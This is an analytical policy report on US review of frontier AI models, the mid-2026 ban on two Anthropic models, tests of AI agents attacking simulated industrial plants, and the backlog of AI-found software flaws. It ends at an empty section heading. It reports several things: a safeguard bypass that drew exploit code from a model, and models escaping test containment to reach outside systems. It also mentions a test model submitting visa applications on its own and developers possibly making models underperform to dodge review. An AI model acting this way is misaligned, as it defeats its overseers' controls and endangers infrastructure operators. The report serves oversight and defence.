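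According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. During the 30 days, few employees would have access to the model, which would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. These precautions are sensible, since outsiders got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to release.

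Testing a nearly finished model gives results that apply to what users will get, including the safeguards. But if testers find a serious weakness on day 25, the developer must fix it within five days or postpone the release. An early test would leave more time for repairs, though it could miss abilities that emerge later in training. A short early test followed by a longer late one would probably work better than either alone.

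The framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release, so it exempts the releases that nobody can reverse. Excluding foreign developers' open models may simply be realistic, because a Chinese company is unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA, but excluding American ones makes less sense.

More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked Trump to release the White House AI framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts the aim of safe innovation but objects to a confidential process. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it.

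The lawsuit has produced very little. In September the government handed over 132 pages with nearly everything of interest redacted, as screenshots in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) show. On October 30 the National Cyber Director's office withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one of them is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the office withheld the records despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

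The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and avoid the "covered" label, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. That reason doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing partners. A water company that wants early access can't check whether it qualifies, because the government hasn't published the criteria.

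Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but nobody outside the process knows whether it could do the same for a covered model.

### The Commerce Department's own tests

The Commerce Department also tests frontier models, under agreements that predate the order. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's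 *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weaker safeguards or none. This lets testers measure capabilities that the public version's refusals might hide. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

The NSA director, not CAISI, decides whether a model is "covered" under the order, and only has to consult others. CAISI's agreements also allow tests after release, when users may have found ways around the safeguards. The agreements cover national security in general, while the order's benchmark is limited to cyber abilities. A developer could take part in one scheme and decline the other.

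The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. A hospital or utility choosing between two models may therefore never learn what CAISI found.

### The June ban on two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on June 9. Researchers at Amazon got around its safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. Officials say Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

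At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models. US export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company argued that recalling models over a narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, provided Congress sets out a fair and transparent process for using it.

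Anthropic later found that models less capable than Fable 5, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the ban and agreed that both were extremely strong.

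These results come from the company the government had punished, but anyone can test other developers' models, so a false claim would have been easy to expose. If the results are right, the ban took almost nothing away from attackers. The government did have some reason to act quickly, because on June 12 it may not have known how broad the bypass was, and a broad one would have given the public most of Mythos's capabilities. But a pause of a few days to find out would have been easier to defend than one of almost three weeks.

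The bypass is an even weaker reason for banning Mythos 5. Mythos 5's users were vetted partners who already had the version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them nothing new. The Commerce Department's letters cite "diversion risks", the possibility that the models might reach the wrong people. That is a reasonable worry about a programme with members in more than 15 countries, but Amazon's report was barely relevant to it.

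Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26 he let organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

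In return, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, DW reports, citing a letter seen by Reuters. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often. For future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised the government early access to the models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers. Lutnick described the talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026), but neither side has explained what that meant.

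Under the ban, organisations that were using Mythos to protect infrastructure also lost access to it, on a Friday evening and without notice. At the end of June, Anthropic was still working to restore access for many of its partners, including those abroad. Robert Lee of Dragos had asked what happens to a plant if its AI supplier vanishes overnight. In this case, the product became unavailable even though the supplier was still operating. An operator that uses a frontier model to watch its network should have another model ready, preferably from a different developer, and should practise working without either.

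Anthropic responded to the episode by proposing a common scale for bypasses, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily other people could find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability. The scale would give officials and companies a shared way to describe a problem, but someone would still have to decide which score justifies withdrawing a model, and that shouldn't be the model's developer.

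### Is the review voluntary in practice?

Three federal arrangements now affect the release of a frontier model, and only one of them gives the government a way to stop it.

| Arrangement | Who runs it | What it involves | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review under the order | NSA and other agencies | Government access for up to 30 days before partners get the model | No |
| CAISI agreements | Commerce Department | Tests before and after release | No |
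| Export controls | Commerce Department | A licence before foreign nationals may use the model | In effect, yes |

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Adam Conner argues that these arrangements amount to a licensing system. The ban on Anthropic's models showed other developers what could happen to them. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

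Conner worries more about abuse. Without public rules, a president could give one political party early access to a model and not the other, or hold up a company that competes with one the president's family had invested in. Conner offers no evidence that either has happened and accepts that the June ban may have been legitimate. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the ban was motivated by security or by a grudge.

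The government holds that developers take part voluntarily. Section 3(c) of the order disclaims licensing, and the order's opening rejects "overly burdensome regulation". The June ban rested on export law, which long predates the order and applies to many other goods. Lutnick justified lifting the ban by citing the Commerce Department's evaluation of the remaining risks. The government's position is legally consistent, because an order that creates no new licensing power can coexist with an older power to restrict exports.

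Licensing is a less convincing description of what developers face. A company that needs a licence breaks the law if it acts without one. No such rule appears to apply to frontier models, so a developer can release one without asking, but officials who object to the release can impose export controls that take effect the same evening. OpenAI's case is better evidence of this pressure than Anthropic's, because the government got what it wanted from OpenAI just by asking. The review is probably voluntary in law but close to compulsory in practice for the few companies with the strongest closed models, and it barely applies to open models and less advanced developers.

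That conclusion relies heavily on two cases from June and July, before the framework was finished. Anthropic has released newer versions of both models since then, and the secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether officials delayed or changed them. The framework may have made the process more orderly. Axios reported in June that OpenAI had called the earlier government reviews unsustainable.

An openly compulsory system might treat developers better. When California's DMV took Waymo off the freeways, it told the company what it had to demonstrate to return. The FAA explains the unsafe condition when it orders an aircraft repair. Anthropic, however, had to work out from conversations what the government thought was wrong with Fable 5. Conner and Anthropic largely agree on this issue, since both want Congress to give the government the power to restrict models and to set limits on that power.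 Congress has several bills before it, including the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

### The Joint Commitment and its deadlines

The administration's next step relied on promises that Trump and six companies made on September 29, when they signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Later reports list SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, is not among the six.

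Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a blog post from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but thinks other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the accord. In October, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's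 leaders warned that delay and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force discussed no new laws or rules. It did commission a report on AI risks, which will cover critical infrastructure.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies and the task force agreed on the following deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

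| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

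Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), suggests that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The meeting does give journalists and Congress something to check on January 1. But *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the accord has no penalty for a company that misses a date.

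The audit is the most useful of these promises and also the vaguest. Each company has to hire its auditor by December 31, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit. Each company will also write its own minimum standards, which are due a month later, so the auditor may have little to audit against at first. The companies also choose the auditors, who may hesitate to criticise a client that could replace them. EU medical device law partly addresses this problem by requiring manufacturers to choose their outside assessor from bodies that a government has approved.

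Infrastructure operators would benefit most if the auditors checked how each company controls access to its strongest models and what it does when someone bypasses the safeguards. The operators would also need to see at least a summary of the results. The published deadlines don't require either. The task force is supposed to settle how the government should handle the technology before its 120 days run out in mid-February, about two weeks after the last deadline.

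## Tests of AI attacks on simulated industrial plants

The NSA keeps its tests of frontier models' hacking skills secret, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of its own several times in 2026. Security companies have also published studies of attacks on industrial systems. In most of these tests the model works as an agent, able to run programs and use the results to choose its next action. Models have improved very quickly at breaking into office networks, but there is less evidence about attacks on plants, and it is harder to interpret.

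### AISI's cyber ranges

AISI gives a model access to a simulated network, a goal and a limit on tokens, then counts how many steps of the attack the model completes. In spring 2026 it used two of these simulated networks, which are called cyber ranges. The Last Ones imitates a small company's network, which AISI thinks a person would need about 20 hours to take over. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system.

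| Model | The Last Ones (32 steps) | Cooling Tower (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the company-network range, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. No model had finished Cooling Tower when AISI tested GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The newer version of Mythos was the first model to finish both the company-network range and Cooling Tower, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

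AISI limited older models such as GPT-4o to 10 million tokens, a tenth of what Mythos got, which could exaggerate the improvement between generations. The smaller budget probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because GPT-4o's progress levelled off early, according to The Decoder.

AISI explained that the first Mythos got stuck in the office network of the Cooling Tower range, so its failure is little evidence of its skill with plant equipment. The newer version, which succeeded a few weeks later, may have done so mainly because it was better at the office part. The two results therefore don't establish that models learned to attack plants in those few weeks. Testers could measure the two skills separately by starting some attempts inside the plant's control network.

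Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. At 95% confidence, a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and one that fails all ten could have a true rate of up to about 26%.

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the office network of a commercial research firm, not a power company. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models received a goal and no further help. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a typical success took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

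Attackers often enter a utility through its office network, but getting from there to the plant is a separate task. In January 2026, attackers using AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI got into the office network of a Mexican water utility but failed to get into its operational technology, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*. They used older models, including GPT-4.1, so their failure is only weak evidence that attackers with newer models would also fail.

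### A real controller and 2,520 attack plans

On September 1, 2026, the security company Forescout published a test on a real programmable logic controller (PLC). Its researchers already had a working attack on one PLC model and wanted AI to adapt it to a similar model from the same maker, WAGO. They gave the AI the existing attack, a copy of the second device's software and the device itself.

The researchers began with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which produced an attack that could crash the controller but not take control of it. They then switched to Claude Opus 4.6, which could hold five times as much material in its context, and gave it more guidance. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of work, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. It ended with Claude running its own code on the controller. Two working variations of the attack followed within 12 minutes. When the researchers tried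 to extend the attack into lasting remote control, Claude permanently disabled the device.

Forescout's test succeeded once, on one device, which is too little to estimate a success rate. The researchers switched to a better model and increased their help at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much the model contributed. Forescout also concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, and without destroying the controller. The study is good evidence that AI can take part in such work but only weak evidence that it can replace an expert. However, Opus 4.6 was already an old model by September, and a current one might have needed less help.

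Frenos, another security company, ran many more attempts but asked the models only to plan attacks. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reported the results on October 21. Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets, such as software that monitors water treatment, and an objective for each attack. It ran nearly 17,000 tests and asked for a complete plan in 2,520 of them.

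| Models | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Three of the ten | About 90% |
| Three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 252. The margin of error on a score of 30% would then be about 6 percentage points, so luck cannot explain most of the differences. Oddly, the three frontier models did much worse than the leaders. Their safeguards may have made them refuse, or they may have been worse at the task. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check which explanation is right or compare one generation of models with the next. The 36.2% score is still worrying because the model that achieved it is open-weight.

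The consultancy Booz Allen came closest to testing a whole attack on a plant. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI agents in the company's isolated laboratory met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. In one case, they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. This is the strongest of these results, but Booz Allen sells cyber defence and used its own laboratory. An independent body should repeat the test on a plant model that it built itself.

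### Why a score can be too high or too low

AISI's scores probably exaggerate what a model could do to a well-defended organisation. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI responded to alarms. An alert security team would have a long time to notice a model that needs 15 hours. AISI had also turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The range was small and had no real users.

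Real plants have other obstacles that a simulated one leaves out, including staff who know how the machinery should behave and, at some plants, separate safety systems that shut the process down. An attacker who wants to cause physical damage has to understand the process as well as the computers. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats knowledge of the process as the main barrier. The security company Kaspersky worries that this barrier will weaken because industrial firms are putting their plant problems into public AI models. A seven-step simulation is unlikely to show how much of that knowledge a model has.

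Forescout's test started from a known flaw and an attack that already worked on a related device. This made the task easier than finding a new flaw, though perhaps not easier than many real attacks, which need only a default password.

Other features of the tests make the danger look smaller than it is. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the 100-million-token limit. At the per-token price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 100 million tokens would cost about $230, and a criminal group could easily afford ten times as much. An attacker can also try again. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, although staff at a real plant may notice the first failed attempt and fix the vulnerability.

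Better tools and prompts could raise the scores too. Frenos's co-founder, Harry Thomas, told Sabin that the company had used a fairly simple set-up and that a better one could have helped the models. AISI did not measure how much the models it tested could help a human attacker. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation significantly understates the risk. Booz Allen has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument seems right, since real attackers can combine a model with other software and their own judgement.

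Failed attacks also matter more in a plant than in an office. A range would score Forescout's last experiment as a failure because the researchers did not get the remote control they wanted, but the utility would still have lost a controller. Tests of plant attacks should therefore count damage to equipment separately from whether the model reached its goal.

AI models would probably do worse than their published scores against a large power company whose security team watches its network all day. They may match or exceed those scores against a small water utility with exposed controllers. AISI concluded in April that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network, a description that fits many small utilities' office systems.

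### Turning a score into a release threshold

A government or developer could use these scores to decide when a model needs tighter control. Suppose a developer must restrict any model that completes a plant range in at least 3 of 10 attempts with its safeguards off. A model with a true success rate of 20% would reach that threshold by luck about 32% of the time, while one with a true rate of 40% would fall short of it about 17% of the time.

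With 100 attempts and a threshold of 30, each of these errors would happen less than 2% of the time. If each attempt cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful attempt on Zero Energy, 100 attempts would cost about $17,000. A frontier developer can easily afford that, so there is little excuse for basing a major release decision on ten attempts.

OpenAI already has a threshold, defined by a description rather than a score. Under its rules, a model is "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra, then unreleased. It later decided that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to OODAloop.

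Crossing the threshold obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards before releasing Astra. OpenAI reports that, on its own set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model's refusals, so the company also restricts and monitors accounts it considers risky. A good threshold needs measurements of both capability and safeguards, because a very capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to release than a less capable one with poor safeguards.

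*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, reports that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws but had no success against "fully hardened targets". Yet the same model beat AISI's hardened network on every completed run. The testers evidently built different defences, so whether a model crosses OpenAI's threshold could depend on whose test OpenAI uses. OpenAI should publish a list of the defences a target must have to count as hardened.

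Secrecy makes such problems harder to find. Because AISI disclosed its network mistake, readers can discount the Zero Energy result a little. If the NSA's classified benchmark contained a similar mistake, outside experts could not point it out, and a developer might face a review because of it. If the threshold is secret, utilities also cannot use it to judge what a model below it can do.

Publishing everything would create a different problem, because developers could train their models on the test. Researchers at Fudan University accepted that risk when they built *AgentCyberRange*, an open set of eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, because they believe a shortage of open ranges makes new dangers hard to see early. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that the tested AI systems also found flaws the researchers had not included, some of them previously unknown. An open range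 lets other laboratories repeat the work, but a high score becomes less informative once the answers are in training data. A regulator could publish the design, the number of attempts and the passing score, and keep the specific flaws secret.

Tests also stop measuring improvement once models reach the maximum score. In Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. On finding and exploiting flaws, the score rose from 85% to 100%. A future model could be much more dangerous and still score 100%, so these tests can no longer show an increase in danger. Irregular's test of avoiding detection can still measure large improvements, since GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, only a point more than its predecessor.

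AISI faces the same problem with Zero Energy, less than eight months after Mythos first beat The Last Ones. Testers can still compare models that always succeed by time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 60% less. But a regulator that relies on a single range should have a harder one ready before models master the first. For infrastructure, the most useful next range would include human defenders and a detailed model of the plant's machinery.

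### Keeping the tests contained

Testers often remove a model's safeguards and give it hacking tools, so they rely on barriers around the test to contain it. In July 2026, developers disclosed that some barriers had failed, letting models under test reach outside computer systems. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blames avoidable mistakes by the people who built the test environments. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University also considers such incidents preventable, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026).

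AISI also had problems and paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, describes three changes: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of test design. AISI could then resume most of its work. It had allowed internet access because real attackers have it. Removing access makes a test safer but less realistic, so the model may score below its real ability. A simulated internet inside the range could restore some realism.

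In a test with real industrial equipment, one bad command can ruin a device before anyone reacts, so monitoring may not be enough. A laboratory that tests attacks on controllers also needs a physical way to cut the power or the network link.

Governments have begun to advise on how to secure AI tests. On October 16, US agencies led by CISA and the NSA issued voluntary guidance for frontier AI developers that also recommends independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). On November 12, Australia published *Securing AI testing environments* for any organisation that tests AI for cyber work, including infrastructure operators.

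The Australian guidance focuses on tests where a model can run code, use passwords or reach a network, or where testers have weakened its safeguards. It advises organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools and access, keep its permissions narrow, use passwords or keys that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or its built-in safeguards. This is sound advice for a utility, which could otherwise expose its live plant while testing a security tool.

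Operators can get useful results from a contained test without putting a real plant at risk. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, so that defenders could find weaknesses before attackers did. The Australian guidance covers the test environment but not agents working in a live service. Forescout thinks the more immediate danger is an authorised agent in a live service taking a wrong action on physical equipment.

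## Gold Eagle and the repair of flaws found by AI

AI models now find software flaws much faster than people fix them. Anthropic (2026) reports on its disclosure dashboard that by November 2 its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The companies and volunteers who maintain that software had fixed 629 of them. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to speed up repairs, but the clearinghouse cannot order anyone to make them. Even when a fix is ready, a power plant or waterworks may have to wait months before installing it.

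### From a code library to a pump

One of the flaws Claude found is in open62541, a free code library that lets industrial machines exchange data. The library checks the size of incoming data by multiplying several numbers. If the numbers are large enough, the result overflows and comes out wrong. Bad data can then pass the check, and the program can write to the wrong part of its memory. Attackers can sometimes use such errors to crash a device or take it over.

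Suppose a manufacturer has built this library into a pump controller, and a waterworks has 40 of these controllers. After the flaw is discovered, repairing it takes six steps.

| Step | Who acts | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | A security firm, or the maintainer | People must reproduce and judge each flaw |
| Private report | The finder, sometimes through a coordinator | Nobody has a full list of the products that contain the library |
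| Patch | The library's maintainer | A few people, often unpaid, face a long queue of reports |
| Public notice | Usually the maintainer | Some maintainers publish a fix without a notice |
| Supplier testing | The controller's manufacturer | Each model needs its own tests, and old models may get no patch |
| Installation | The waterworks | The next planned outage may be months away |

Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how much it can disclose. Six security firms reproduce its findings, judge how serious they are and write the reports. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through this process. Anthropic attributes the delay to a lack of capacity. It sent another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. This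 is faster for Anthropic but leaves the maintainers to identify the false alarms.

The *CVD Guide* from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes disclosure as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one. That question is hard to answer for a software library, whose maintainer probably doesn't know every manufacturer that uses it. A component list, like the one section 524B requires for new medical devices, would show the waterworks at once whether its controllers were affected. CISA also coordinates reports on control systems and tries to inform everyone involved at the same time, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.

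The public notice usually includes a CVE number, a standard label that lets operators and security tools refer to the same flaw. The notice also alerts attackers, who can use AI to write an attack on a newly announced flaw within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It also cites a March finding by the security company Mandiant that patches arrived an average of seven days after attacks. If a maintainer fixes the library without a notice, the waterworks may never learn that it needs the update, but a skilled attacker can still spot the change in the code.

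### How large the backlog is

Reports on the backlog often mix different counts. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* compares that number with 97 patches and places all the flaws in open-source projects. But Techzine reports that Anthropic's own scan of open-source software had produced 23,019 findings at that stage, of which the model rated only 6,202 as serious. The 10,000 must therefore include flaws from elsewhere, presumably the partners' own products, so 97 out of 10,000 isn't the real repair rate.

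The most widely quoted percentages come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Garrity counted 26,153 findings from the open-source scan. About 10% had reached Anthropic's public ledger, and 0.8% were marked there as fixed.

| Count | What it includes | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Serious flaws found by Glasswing's first partners | Unclear | Unclear |
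| 26,153 | Findings from the open-source scan, about September | 202 in the ledger, 421 on the dashboard | 0.8% or 1.6% |
| 37,966 | Findings from the same scan by November 2 | 629 | 1.7% |
| 5,087 | Those that maintainers had received by November 2 | 629 | 12.4% |

Garrity's percentages therefore can't be applied to the partners' 10,000 flaws. They also make repair look worse than it is, because most of the 26,153 candidates were unchecked. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone reviewed it. Anthropic's dashboard also showed more than twice as many fixes as its ledger.

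The last row of the table is the best measure of how maintainers are coping, although some of them had received their reports only days earlier. The share was similar in the spring, when they had fixed 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14%. Maintainers are now fixing many more flaws, but the number of reports has grown about as fast. The newsletter Resilient Cyber puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, though that presumably excludes the hundreds of flaws still waiting for a patch. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting.

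Maintainers also tend to rate the flaws as less severe than Claude does. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that more than nine in ten reviewed findings are real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

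Five findings are too few to outweigh the thousands that the security firms have confirmed. But the firms count a bug as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. So most of the findings are probably real bugs, but many are less dangerous than Claude rated them. If the maintainers' ratings held for the whole scan, the 6,202 serious findings would shrink to about 3,500, which would still be a lot of work. The bigger problem is that when a model rates nearly everything as urgent, its ratings don't help maintainers decide what to fix first.

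The maintainers can also underrate a flaw in their library because they don't know that the library runs a town's pumps. The manufacturer and the waterworks therefore need to judge the danger again for their own equipment.

More money has gone to repairs. In March the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from seven AI and technology companies to help maintainers deal with reports, according to the Atlantic Council. In August Anthropic committed $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly for patching, The Next Web (2026) reports. The credits pay for AI use, which helps with writing patches, but maintainers still need time to review them. In October Anthropic also launched OSS Scanner, which will help maintainers only if it reduces the work of checking and fixing flaws as well as finding them.

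### What Gold Eagle is supposed to do

The White House launched the Gold Eagle clearinghouse on July 14, 2026. Its legal basis is section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The same order set up the voluntary review of frontier models. The law firm Steptoe lists the clearinghouse's official members as the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director, and the heads of the NSA and CISA. The Treasury houses it. AI developers, open-source groups and infrastructure companies can join voluntarily, but the White House did not name the participants when it announced the launch.

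Gold Eagle is meant to stop participants from scanning the same code twice, confirm that reported flaws are real, rank them, and get patches to the organisations that need them. Reports come in through VINCE, a platform run by CERT/CC, where software removes duplicates and ranks the reports before analysts take over. Engineers from government and industry would then work on the fixes, a senior official said in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

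If Gold Eagle works, it could notice that four companies had reported the same flaw in open62541 and send the maintainer one report instead of four. It could then tell water utilities which controllers contain the library and how to protect them until a patch is ready.

The clearinghouse relies on "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", according to the White House (2026), and none of these lets it compel a private company to fix a flaw. The FAA can ground an unrepaired airliner, but Gold Eagle has no similar power over a maintainer, a manufacturer or a waterworks. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes a little further. Since September 11 it has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

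Gold Eagle is voluntary, so it depends on companies being willing to disclose their weaknesses. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting flaws to Gold Eagle. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some of this liability, and the official quoted by The Record said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. The law was due to expire on September 30, and the House voted to extend it only until December 11, according to *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026). Such a short extension makes it hard for a company's lawyers to approve a long-term arrangement. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, suggests that contracts with Gold Eagle could provide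 some protection if the law lapses.

### The criticism and the record so far

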